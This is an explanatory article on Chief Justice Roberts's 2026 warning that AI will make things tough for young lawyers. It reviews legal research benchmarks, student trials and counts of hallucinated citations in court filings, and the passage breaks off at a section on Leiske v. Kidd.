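# Chief Justice Roberts's warning that AI will make things tough for young lawyers

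## What did Roberts say at Rice, and what had he said about AI before?

John Roberts has led the Supreme Court and the federal judiciary as Chief Justice of the United States since 2005. In a public conversation at Rice University in Houston on 17 March 2026, he discussed how artificial intelligence would affect the legal profession and predicted that "it's going to be really tough for young lawyers." His reason was AI's speed. According to one paraphrase, AI can now do in minutes a review of statutes that once took junior lawyers days.

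To judge that prediction one has to know what firms pay young lawyers to do, and what sort of AI he had in mind.

### How lawyers start out

In the United States, students go to law school for three years after earning a bachelor's degree, then take the bar exam, a licensing test that each state runs itself. Those who want to join a large firm usually work at one for a summer during law school. The firm gives these summer associates samples of the real work and, if all goes well, offers them jobs that begin after graduation. They return as associates, salaried lawyers who own no part of the firm, and are called junior associates for the first few years. Around the eighth to tenth year, the firm may promote an associate to partner, a senior lawyer who usually shares in the firm's ownership and profits. Most associates leave without becoming partners and go to smaller firms, companies' legal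 departments or government.

Many graduates take other routes. Small firms, prosecutors and public defenders often hire new lawyers without a summer programme, and some graduates spend their first year or two as law clerks, researching and drafting for judges. Roberts clerked twice, for Judge Henry Friendly and then for William Rehnquist at the Supreme Court, before he joined the Reagan administration and later went into private practice.

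Junior associates spend most of their day reading and writing first drafts. In a lawsuit, that can mean searching thousands of the other side's emails for the few that matter, or checking that each case cited in a brief supports the sentence that cites it. When one company buys another, it means reading the acquired company's contracts for clauses that a change of owner would trigger. Someone more senior then reads the result, corrects it and decides what to tell the client. Firms charge for much of this work by the billable hour, at a set rate, so a client can be billed for about 25 hours when a job takes a junior associate three days.

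Roberts's example comes closest to what lawyers call a statutory survey, in which they find every law on one point across many jurisdictions and compare the results. Suppose a lender wants to know how much notice it must give before it repossesses a car. A junior associate goes state by state, finds the provision, checks that the legislature has not amended it since, reads the definitions and exceptions (which may be in another chapter), looks for court decisions that have changed its meaning, and enters the answer in a table with fifty rows. Few of these steps are hard, but there are many of them, and an error in one row can get the client sued in that state.

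The AI in question is the large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which has learned from an enormous body of text to answer questions and draft documents. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually follows. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Further training rewards answers that people rate as helpful or that pass some check, which makes the model usable as an assistant.

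The basic procedure does not guarantee that a likely sentence is true. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination, and in law these include invented citations. In *Several items re*, Christian relays Ed Walters's explanation that when the model reaches a spot where a brief would normally have a citation, it produces one with a plausible volume number and excellent formatting, for a case that does not exist. Walters also counts citations to real cases that do not support the point as hallucinations.

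Lawyers adopted these systems anyway. Main (2026), in *Can law schools learn from computer science programs*, says lawyers use AI for tasks including research, drafting, contract review and handling large volumes of information. These tasks are nearly the same as a junior associate's duties. Main also expects new graduates to encounter the tools immediately.

### The conversation at the Baker Institute

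Roberts came to Rice to look back on two decades as chief justice, and the event had little to do with technology. James A. Baker III, who was Ronald Reagan's White House chief of staff when Roberts was a junior lawyer there, had invited him to the university's Baker Institute for Public Policy. Rice announced an hour-long conversation in Stude Concert Hall with Lee Rosenthal, a senior federal trial judge in Houston, who asked the questions.

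Coverage of the event focused on politics. Less than a month earlier, the Court had struck down President Trump's global tariffs by six votes to three, and Trump had called the justices who ruled against him "fools" and "lapdogs", as Stohr reported in *Roberts Slams ‘Dangerous’ Attacks on Supreme Court Justices* (2026). Roberts did not mention Trump at Rice, but he said that "personally directed hostility is dangerous, and it's got to stop." That evening, Bashman (2026) linked to ten reports of the event on his court news blog, How Appealing, from outlets including The New York Times and Courthouse News Service. All ten headlines were about attacks on judges. *Chief Justice Deflects Criticism of SCOTUS at Texas Appearance* (Elliott, 2026), a long account for Texas lawyers, covered the history of the Court and the length of oral arguments. Neither it nor the Houston Press report mentioned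 AI.

Business Insider reported the AI remarks two days later, on 19 March. Its headline appears on a news aggregator's page, Ground News' *Chief Justice John Roberts says in the age of AI* (2026), with "really tough for young lawyers" in quotation marks. The opening lines there add that Roberts had asked his son to show him what AI could do. The son had it make a song about the family dog, and Roberts was "completely befuddled." It seems right to treat Roberts as an expert on legal research but a layman on AI, since he has known the research firsthand since the 1970s and apparently knows what AI does with it only as an impressed observer.

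The final authority for his exact words is the recording, which the Baker Institute put on YouTube as "A Conversation with John G. Roberts, Jr., Chief Justice of the United States". In print, Rice University's *Inside the court* has the longest direct quotation on AI. It begins with Roberts recalling the first word processor he saw, as a law clerk in 1980, and remarking how much faster technology has changed since. The comparison is a little misleading, because the word processor took over retyping, which was mostly secretaries' work, while the machine he went on to describe takes over an assignment a senior lawyer would have given to another lawyer.

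Roberts said people thinking of law school "have to realize that it's going to be a different job." He then acted out an office exchange in which someone starts to assign research in the usual way but ends with "Just ask AI." Much of the argument depends on his next sentence: "AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers." He concluded, "Work will change."

The scene has two possible readings. The senior lawyer may put the question to AI directly, without involving the junior associate, which would threaten the associate's job. Or the senior lawyer may tell the associate to ask AI, which would mainly change what the job involves. The associate would still have an assignment, but a shorter and odder one of asking the question well and checking the answer. "A different job" fits the second reading better, while "really tough" fits either.

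The comparison of minutes with days has weaker support than those quotations because it is a paraphrase and Rice University does not include it. An automated news digest, The Gentle Light's *Chief Justice John Roberts says AI may make work harder*, gives a milder version, in which AI can complete some tasks much faster, making things particularly hard for young lawyers. The gist is the same, so there is little reason to doubt that he made the point. But without checking the recording, there isn't enough support to treat "minutes" as a measurement or to quote the phrase as his.

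The same digest is the source for his remark that partners' jobs will probably change too and for the advice that future lawyers will need to be "nimble". *Chief Justice Roberts Uses Word "Tough" for Future of Young Lawyers* (Genova, 2026) also includes that word. Genova is a career coach, and her blog post mixes his remarks with her own forecasts, so it is a weak source. She writes that Roberts sketched a time frame of four to five years and said there would always be a place for the best and brightest. If that is accurate, he was warning about the typical beginner around 2030, and a top graduate with a job offer in 2026 had less to fear.

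### Judges and the odds

According to The Gentle Light, Roberts also cautioned that judges may feel pressure when AI gives probabilistic answers about how a case will come out. For example, a judge might lean towards the defendant when a program that both sides have consulted puts the plaintiff's chances at 80 per cent. That figure is only a forecast of what judges tend to do, not a legal argument, but the judge could still feel a need to explain ruling the other way. Genova adds, as a motive, that judges do not want their decisions appealed.

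Josh Blackman, a law professor in Houston, quoted the interview at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026). By his account, Roberts suggested that judges would need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with what AI says, and called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge". Courage was Roberts's theme that day, and disagreeing with AI was one of several examples he gave, along with the signers of the Declaration of Independence and John Jay, the first chief justice.

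Machines that forecast rulings are not new. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman recalls a league he founded in 2009 in which people predicted Supreme Court decisions; the best players got up to 85 per cent right. An algorithm he developed with colleagues peaked at roughly 70 per cent around 2016. Always guessing "reverse" would have done nearly as well, since the Court reverses the lower court in well over half the cases it hears. Blackman now thinks anyone can get a far more accurate forecast by asking an AI agent, though this is his judgement and not a test result.

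On 30 March, thirteen days after the Rice event, Justice Samuel Alito jokingly asked a lawyer at oral argument whether the Court should ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to decide the case. The lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, had used Claude to automate a Supreme Court argument. He answered that he adhered to the wise judgment of the Court, and the transcript records laughter. Writing about the exchange, Blackman guessed that lawyers would now be more reluctant to admit to using AI at all.

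### The 2023 report and the Georgetown talk

Roberts's annual report on the federal judiciary, released on 31 December 2023, was mainly about AI. He placed it at the end of a long line of office equipment. *AI Judges* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, summarizes that line as running from the inkwell and quill through typewriters to personal computers, with the courts adopting each a little later than everyone else. Roberts also praised e-discovery, the use of software to search electronic files for evidence, for helping lawyers cope with an "explosion" of such material. He treated the automation of this work, which junior lawyers had long done, as a gain in efficiency.

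Roberts mainly hoped that AI could greatly increase access to key information "for lawyers and non-lawyers alike". He had in mind people who cannot afford a lawyer and need to find and fill in the right court form. In the same passage, which AEI's *Calling Balls and Strikes on Artificial Intelligence with Justice Roberts* quotes with approval, he saw a risk of "invading privacy interests and dehumanizing the law." He expected that legal research might soon be "unimaginable" without AI. Nover's *Courting AI opportunities (and hallucinations)* sets this forecast beside Roberts's warning about lawyers who had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, a practice Roberts called "always a bad idea." He concluded that any use of AI called for "caution and humility", a phrase that Sherman (2024) reported to a general audience in *John Roberts’ annual report for the Supreme Court*.

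In 2023, Roberts did not think that AI would replace judges. He said that cameras can make line calls in tennis because whether a ball is out has an exact answer, while legal decisions often fall in "gray areas" that need human judgment. Amy Howe, who covers the Court, contrasted this with his well-known comparison of judges to umpires calling balls and strikes. He was already uneasy about AI predictions, though at that time they concerned defendants' behaviour rather than judges', as they did by 2026. He noted that using AI to estimate whether a criminal defendant will flee or reoffend had raised concerns about due process, reliability and bias.

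Critics faulted the report mostly for what it left out. Mystal (2024), in *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced*, accused Roberts of writing about robots to avoid the ethics scandals then surrounding the Court. That may be a fair complaint about his priorities, but it does not address what he wrote about AI. Matthew Butterick, in *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*, made an objection that bears directly on the later warning. Butterick is not neutral, since he is a lawyer and programmer who has helped bring lawsuits against AI companies. He pointed out that lawyers are part of the courts' "technology stack", and was surprised that Roberts did not examine this. Courts depend on what lawyers submit to them, so a change in how lawyers work also changes the courts. Butterick also disliked how easily the report moved from phones that recognise faces to AI in litigation,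 where a mistake is far more serious than a failed attempt to unlock a phone.

Roberts referred to beginners indirectly in his 2023 report. He mentioned that AI could apparently earn Bs on law school assignments and pass the bar exam, and that law professors viewed this with "both awe and angst". He did not discuss what would happen to the students.

Roberts took questions from the graduating class at Georgetown University's law school on 12 May 2025. The talk made news for topics other than AI. Bloomberg's *Chief Justice Roberts Says Court Criticism Shouldn’t Be Personal* (2025) led with his view that criticism is good "so long as it is not trashing the justices." Georgetown Law reported his remarks on how often the justices agree, what he had learned about writing from the judges he clerked for, and career setbacks that turn out to be lucky. This was traditional advice for new lawyers,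 and it assumed that there would be entry-level jobs for them.

Roberts had already said that he expected AI to transform legal research and that he worried about its errors. At Rice ten months later, in 2026, he also asked who had been doing that research, which seems to be new. He spoke differently about errors as well. In 2023 he had treated invented citations as a reason for humility, but at Rice he described mistakes as something AI has in common with the people it might replace.

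### What the warning claims

Roberts's warning is too vague to test as he stated it. "Tough" can't be measured, and his sentence about mistakes would be true even if AI made ten times as many as a young lawyer does.

One claim is that AI does the work of a junior associate much faster. If a survey of statutes takes a person three eight-hour days and a machine ten minutes, the machine is 144 times as fast. That counts only the time to produce a draft, which someone must check before a partner can send it to a client. If checking the draft's fifty rows takes a full day, the whole process is only about three times as fast. A fair test would time the work until there is an answer a lawyer would sign. It would also cover several kinds of task, since a result for statutes may not hold for contracts or emails.

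Roberts's remark about mistakes implies that AI's errors are comparable to a beginner's, but they could be similar in number and still differ in kind. Overlooking an amendment is an ordinary mistake for a junior associate, and supervisors know to look for it, but hardly any junior associate invents a case. The number of errors matters to a firm, as do the harm each would do and the likelihood that the usual review would catch it. AI might do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

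The claim that beginners will be worse off covers two possibilities. The first is that they may find fewer jobs. A fall in hiring would not by itself show that Roberts was right, because firms also cut back when business is slow or interest rates rise. The fall would have to be measured against how many beginners firms would have hired without AI. Fast, accurate AI would not necessarily reduce hiring, either. A firm whose research becomes cheaper might dismiss its juniors, or it might take on work that clients previously thought too expensive.

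Young lawyers may instead find jobs but learn less in them. Roberts told a story at Rice that illustrates this risk, though he did not mention AI in it. According to Houston Press, when Roberts was a clerk, Rehnquist advised him to shorten a piece of legal writing by keeping the topic sentences and moving everything else into footnotes. After Roberts did so, Rehnquist told him, "Now take out the footnotes." The lesson worked because Roberts had written the long version himself and had to cut most of it. We would need experiments to find out whether beginners learn as much from trimming a draft that AI wrote. If they don't, a firm could keep all its junior associates and still produce worse lawyers in ten years.

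If Genova is right about the four to five years, the hard period would come in 2030 or 2031. Healthy hiring in 2026 therefore wouldn't refute Roberts, and a slump in 2026 would mean either that he had been too cautious or that something other than AI caused it.

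## Can AI do in minutes the research that took junior lawyers days?

AI can draft a statutory survey in a few minutes to about an hour, but checking the draft can easily take most of a day.

The "days" in Roberts's comparison fit a simple research question, but harder ones take far longer by hand. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) cite an estimate of three months for a thorough manual survey. They also describe how about half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months updating a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws.

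### From the question to the table

A language model without access to the statutes answers from its training, which works badly for state law. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. The models had no search tools and ran with little or no reasoning. They were right in 48 to 68 per cent of their answers about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21 to 28 per cent of those about parents. Many of the wrong answers were limits from other states. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit for infants in New Mexico. Other wrong answers had been correct some years earlier.

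Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. Software first splits the statutes into passages and computes a long list of numbers to represent each passage's meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software computes numbers for it too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest (many systems also match keywords), and adds them to the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them.

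Retrieval reduces invention but doesn't end it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites one study in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so on at least 58 per cent. Because these are separate studies, the gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps. Surveys pose a further problem because the search normally fetches a limited number of best matches. That is fine when one passage holds the answer, but a survey needs every relevant provision in fifty codes, and the model can't use a provision that the search didn't fetch.

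A Stanford group built its Statutory Research Assistant, STARA, to address that difficulty. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how STARA splits a statutory code into pieces of roughly 1,000 words. It adds to each piece the headings above it, the definitions that apply to it, and the beginning or end of any sentence that runs across several numbered items. A broad keyword filter then picks out several thousand candidates, and a language model checks each one separately against the user's criteria.

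In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran STARA and the survey tools of the two big legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, on state unemployment insurance laws. They then reviewed the errors and found some at every stage of the work.

The lawyer first has to define the question. For the lender who wants to repossess cars, that means deciding whether a lease counts as a loan and whether a letter that arrives after the repossession counts as notice. A junior associate who runs into such a doubt in the third state can ask the partner and start again. A survey tool normally applies one prompt to all fifty states, so the user has to settle these doubts in advance. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, roughly fifty words, so Afane and colleagues had to condense their explanations heavily. Some of STARA's errors also came from the prompt, which did not specify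 whether to count a rule that had expired but remained in the code.

The next step is to search for candidate provisions. Federal law requires unemployment coverage for workers at a nonprofit only if it employs at least four people in twenty weeks of the year. Some states require coverage at more nonprofits, but their wording varies so much that STARA's keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant provision before it reached the model. The questions about nonprofits and part-time work produced 24 of STARA's 69 misses. STARA also searched only statutes, so it could not find the rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, which are in regulations or policy documents.

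A provision in the code is not necessarily in force. Vermont's section on extended unemployment benefits still contains a wage test for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, directly above the test that replaced it. A search for the old test will find it, and a careless reader will record it as current law. STARA made a similar mistake with a Michigan benefit formula, even though its answer quoted the formula's end date in 2000.

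The opposite error is to use the newest version of a law when an older one governs the events. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models for both errors in *Asking For An Old Friend*, using 312 questions on German statutes. Their remedy is to work out the date of the events first, then retrieve only the version in force on that date.

Reading the provision correctly probably takes the most legal skill. One question was whether Utah lets people keep overpaid benefits if the overpayment was the agency's fault. It doesn't, because one subsection still requires them to return the benefits. But another subsection bars the agency from recovering its attorney fees and costs in that situation, which can be misread as a yes. Westlaw's tool repeatedly mistook laws on deducting child support from unemployment benefits for laws on deducting food stamp debts.

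The context STARA attaches to each passage helps a good deal. When Surani and colleagues searched for federal crimes with a stripped-down version, it flagged 99 per cent of the known ones, but 42 per cent of what it flagged was something else, which they suspect included civil penalties. With better instructions and the full context, that share fell to 2 per cent.

Then the lawyer compares the states and writes up the result. The comparison is useful only if every row follows the same standard, and LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, did poorly at this. Afane and colleagues asked it 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all states and once in batches of three states, and 12 of the answers changed. Its accuracy was 66 per cent in the full survey and 83 per cent in the smaller batches. Language models are good at writing up results, but more text doesn't always help. For Alabama, Westlaw's tool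 gave the right answer along with irrelevant references, which a checker would also have to read.

### How much time checking leaves

Checking for these errors reduces the time AI saves, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose a survey covers fifty states and a junior associate needs 30 minutes for each. By hand, that takes 25 hours, or about three working days. If AI drafts the whole table in 10 minutes and a lawyer spends 6 minutes checking each state, the checking takes 5 hours and the whole job takes 5 hours 10 minutes.

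That is nearly five times as fast as the manual survey, a difference clients would notice on their bills. But the AI's drafting of the table takes only 3 per cent of the total time, so making it instant would save just ten minutes more. Checking time affects the total far more. If checking took 15 minutes a state, the total would be 12 hours 40 minutes, about half the time of the manual survey.

In six minutes, a lawyer can perhaps open the section the AI cited, read it and look for amendments, but that isn't enough time to find a law the AI missed. An empty row has no citation to open, so the lawyer must trust it or repeat the search. If 20 of the 50 rows are empty and the lawyer redoes them all by hand, the total is 13 hours 10 minutes.

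### Scores on real statutes

Researchers measure a tool's false alarms by precision, the share of its findings that are correct, and its misses by recall, the share of the correct provisions that it finds. Poor precision gives the checker more to read and throw out, but poor recall is worse because the provisions the tool missed don't appear in its results.

The tools differed widely on one question in the test by Afane and colleagues. States normally look at a person's wages over a fixed period of four quarters to decide whether they qualify for unemployment benefits, but some allow a different period for people who fall short. The tools had to identify those states. The Department of Labor's lawyers had listed 38 and missed a 39th, Missouri. Westlaw's tool named 49 states, of which 38 were right, giving it 97 per cent recall and 78 per cent precision. Naming all fifty states would have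 scored slightly higher on both. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, of which 16 were right, giving it 41 per cent recall and 84 per cent precision. STARA named 37, of which 36 were right, giving it 92 per cent recall and 97 per cent precision.

The table below shows the results for all 1,647 yes-or-no questions in the test. The last column converts accuracy into the expected number of errors in a fifty-row table.

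| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong rows in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25 |
| Ordinary retrieval, best earlier result | 57% | 81% | 66% | 17 |
| Westlaw AI | 50% | 91% | 58% | 21 |
| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 29% | 64% | 18 |
| STARA, as first scored | 76% | 87% | 83% | 8 or 9 |
| STARA, after corrections | 94% | 89% | 92% | 4 |

Afane and colleagues graded the tools against the Department of Labor's comparison, and STARA at first appeared to have produced 181 false positives. When they read the statutes, they found that 135 of these were real provisions the government's lawyers had missed, including nine in Michigan.

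The corrected score slightly favours STARA, because the researchers, some of whom developed it, rechecked all of its false alarms but only a sample of its competitors'. The uncorrected 83 per cent is fairer to compare with the Westlaw and LexisNexis scores. Still, a full recheck probably wouldn't have helped Westlaw's tool much. On the three questions where the researchers checked every apparent false alarm, 5 of Westlaw's 47 were real provisions, compared with 7 of STARA's 9.

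The omissions also suggest that the human research AI would replace is itself prone to error. If the lawyers missed 135 provisions, their table was wrong on at least 8 per cent of the questions, which is about the error rate of the corrected STARA. A few of the omissions are judgement calls, such as whether a Minnesota scheme for training entrepreneurs counts as self-employment assistance. But these lawyers were specialists who had months, and there is no obvious reason to expect a junior associate with three days to miss less.

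LexisNexis advertises that surveys which "traditionally required weeks of painstaking research" now take minutes. STARA, the most accurate tool, was slower, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or around 50 minutes when four searches ran at once. "Minutes" is therefore roughly right even for STARA, but only for producing the draft.

Surani and colleagues also timed people on a smaller job. San Francisco wanted a list of all its commissions, boards and similar bodies, which it created in its municipal code and in thousands of separate resolutions. Two city employees each searched part of the code for about two hours and found 60 and 86 per cent of the bodies already known to be in it. At that pace, the full list would have taken 8.5 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. STARA took 20 minutes, making it 25 to 40 times as fast, and used 86 cents' worth of computing.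 It found all 111 known bodies plus 33 others, with a precision of 94 per cent. The 20 minutes exclude the time needed to check the results and merge duplicates, which STARA does not do.

General-purpose research agents did far worse on this sort of exhaustive search, at least in early 2025. When asked to list every federal crime, OpenAI's Deep Research found 84 provisions and Google's found 282, while STARA found 1,983. Westlaw's tool cited 121 provisions that do not exist.

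AI may be capable of better scores than these, since STARA ran its 2025 searches on Llama 3.3, a model that was already modest then. But its recall fell from above 99 per cent on a single code to 89 per cent across fifty, so the variety of the states' wording is a real obstacle. The results for unemployment insurance also may not carry over to other areas of law.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the commercial tools have improved since then. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on STARA, as saying that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI performs. Good tests are expensive, and much of the data they require is confidential.

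### What newer models can do

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, though it covers legal research in general. Practising lawyers wrote 413 questions on US law, each with a reference answer and a list of points that a correct answer must contain. The study gave thirteen AI models tools for searching the web and court decisions, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained every point and its citations were valid.

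Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 per cent of its answers fully correct and a score of 85.4 per cent with partial credit. Without the search tools, it got only 8.7 per cent fully correct, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law.

Scores rose quickly over the following months. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77 per cent, 12 points above Opus 4.8 on the same 208 questions. It took an average of 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question. Muse Spark 1.3 Max got one fewer question right, but took 5 minutes and cost $0.59 per question. Few junior associates could read the relevant cases in that time, so Roberts was right about the speed.

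An answer in this test has to contain about nine required points on average. If a model got each point right independently of the others, it would need to be right about 94 per cent of the time on each to produce 56 per cent perfect answers (0.94 to the ninth power is about 0.57). That makes a good draft for a lawyer who checks the answer and fills the gaps, but a lawyer who sent answers to clients unread would send an imperfect one about 44 per cent of the time. Across the thirteen models in the original test, Drozdov and colleagues found that 29.5 per cent of answers missed a point of the highest importance, usually the central conclusion.

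Questions that resemble a statutory survey were among the harder ones. The thirteen models fully answered 27.2 per cent of all questions, but only 21.5 per cent of the 48 that involved comparing jurisdictions. That gap might be partly chance, because there were so few such questions. The evidence of this weakness is firmer in a broader group of 116 questions that required the model to reconcile several authorities, and every model did worse on them. The models had no particular trouble with whether a rule was still good law, which suggests that search tools largely fix the out-of-date answers that Feng found.

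State law also seems harder for AI than federal law. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI search agents on civic information, average accuracy fell from 65.6 per cent on federal questions to 56.7 per cent on local ones, with the states in between. This may be because official local sources are scarce in the text that models learn from. GPT-5.4, however, did slightly better on local questions.

The legal research benchmark doesn't include a score for lawyers. They might not score very highly under the same rules, since those who helped calibrate the grading agreed with the majority verdict on only 83.4 per cent of the points. An earlier study by the same company did include lawyers. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), both specialized legal tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers, and the specialized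 tools were better at citing sources. The article concludes, more mildly than its headline, that AI is "rapidly closing the quality gap" with human researchers. The study covered general research questions and left out tasks such as drafting court papers.

### Trials with law students

All of these scores are for AI working alone. A firm would want to know what happens when a beginner uses it, and the best evidence for that is a randomized controlled trial, in which people are randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

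*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial on legal analysis. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster on every kind of task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

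The second trial used two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex, used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on legal sources. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, the researchers recruited 127 students from Michigan and the University of Minnesota to do six tasks each, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. If everyone finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work. (Clio, which now owns Vincent, puts the number of students at 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*) The tasks included an email to a client, a contract, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*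 (Barry, 2024), describes them as typical of what a junior associate has to do.

This time quality improved as well. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), covering the first version of the results, reported that both tools had made the work substantially better on four of the six tasks. The published article, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues' *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), found statistically significant productivity gains of 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six. For work of equal quality, a three-hour task would take two hours with the smallest gain and about an hour and twenty minutes with the largest. The students did especially well with AI on the more complex tasks, such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

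Students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations, according to a summary in AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a tool combining retrieval with a reasoning model might do better than either. The models on the legal research leaderboard now do roughly that, since they reason and can search.

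OpenAI and vLex let the students use their products for free but did not pay for the study. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that two law firms and the two law schools paid for it.

These gains are much smaller than the 25 to 40 times in San Francisco, probably because the students had to turn the AI's output into finished work. That makes the trial a better guide to what a firm would save, but it doesn't establish how much faster a junior associate is today. The models are about two years old and newer ones have surpassed them, so the gains may well be larger now. The participants were students, who may have had less practice than associates at spotting a bad answer and didn't risk losing a client if they missed one. The tasks were also short, and none was a fifty-state survey, where the checker has to stay careful through every state despite getting tired. And the trial measured the students'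 time, not that of the senior lawyer who would normally review their work.

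## Are AI's mistakes like those of young lawyers?

Young lawyers make four of the five common kinds of mistake that AI makes in legal research. They misdescribe cases, miss relevant ones, rely on outdated law and reason badly, but they almost never invent a case. They also learn from correction in a way that AI does not.

When a user points out a language model's error, the model itself doesn't change. It can take the correction into account for the rest of that conversation, and a firm can save the correction as a standing instruction for later ones. For a more lasting fix, the developer has to change the model or the software around it. But that change reaches every user at once, whereas each year's new associates have to learn the same lessons again.

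### Five kinds of error

A junior associate may copy a citation wrongly, but would have to commit fraud to invent a case, complete with parties, a judge and quotations. A firm would probably dismiss someone for that. A supervisor can't tell from how a case looks that it was invented, but can usually find out immediately by looking it up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. One tool compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million.

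A lookup shows that a case exists, but someone still has to read it to find out what the court decided. LexisNexis plans to label some hallucinations as fictional quotations from real cases or fictional holdings (decisions) attributed to them, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Beginners misdescribe cases too. A court often sets out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a hurried reader can mistake that passage for the court's own view. A supervisor who reads the case can show the associate where the court begins to reject the argument, and the associate will probably look for that point next time.

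Nothing in a draft shows that an authority is missing, so unless the supervisor knows the field, the other side may be the first to notice. Beginners often miss things too, but one correction can prevent many later misses. STARA missed the part-time work rules of three states because it searched only statutes. An associate told about the first miss would have checked the regulations in the other two states.

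Relying on outdated law is also a common beginner's error, and firms routinely catch it with a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case and flags the case if a higher court has overturned it. After one embarrassing reminder, an associate rarely forgets to use it again. A developer can also connect an AI system to a citator, which would be more reliable than telling the model to be careful.

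Faulty reasoning takes longer to correct in people than other mistakes do. Hicks reports that Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A nervous first-year associate might make either mistake. A lawyer has to know the client and the case to catch it, and the associate may need several years of such corrections to develop the same sense of what matters.

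Associates who are unsure of the law tend to write vaguely about it, which has also helped supervisors spot weak paragraphs, but AI removes that clue. Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* describes a British junior lawyer's note on whether a commercial claim had come too late. The note was clearly organised and confident, and a problem with the line of cases it relied on emerged only on review. The article argues that a junior who hasn't worked through the cases is less likely to see where the law is uncertain or the facts do not fit.

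Roberts's comparison holds for most kinds of error, but a supervisor who reviews an AI draft the way they would review an associate's will miss more errors.

### How often courts find invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he counts cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

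Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number of cases with licensed lawyers at more than 800. UNC Law Library reported that the database had 1,058 US cases at the start of June, about 40 per cent of them involving attorneys. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones.

The numbers seem to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had counted 117 in the fourth by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

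The fall may turn out smaller than it looks. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 for that period. The rest are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found late. If so, the counts for recent quarters will also grow as he finds more.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That seems fair when courts receive millions of filings a year. UNC Law Library's librarian was more worried, because the count includes only people who got caught and whose judge wrote about it. We can't tell from either view whether AI errs more often than a beginner. Charlotin records whether a lawyer used the AI, but not how senior the lawyer was. Nobody keeps a comparable list of young lawyers' mistakes, and supervisors correct most of those before they leave the office.

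### The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*

In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers in 2023 cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fakes.

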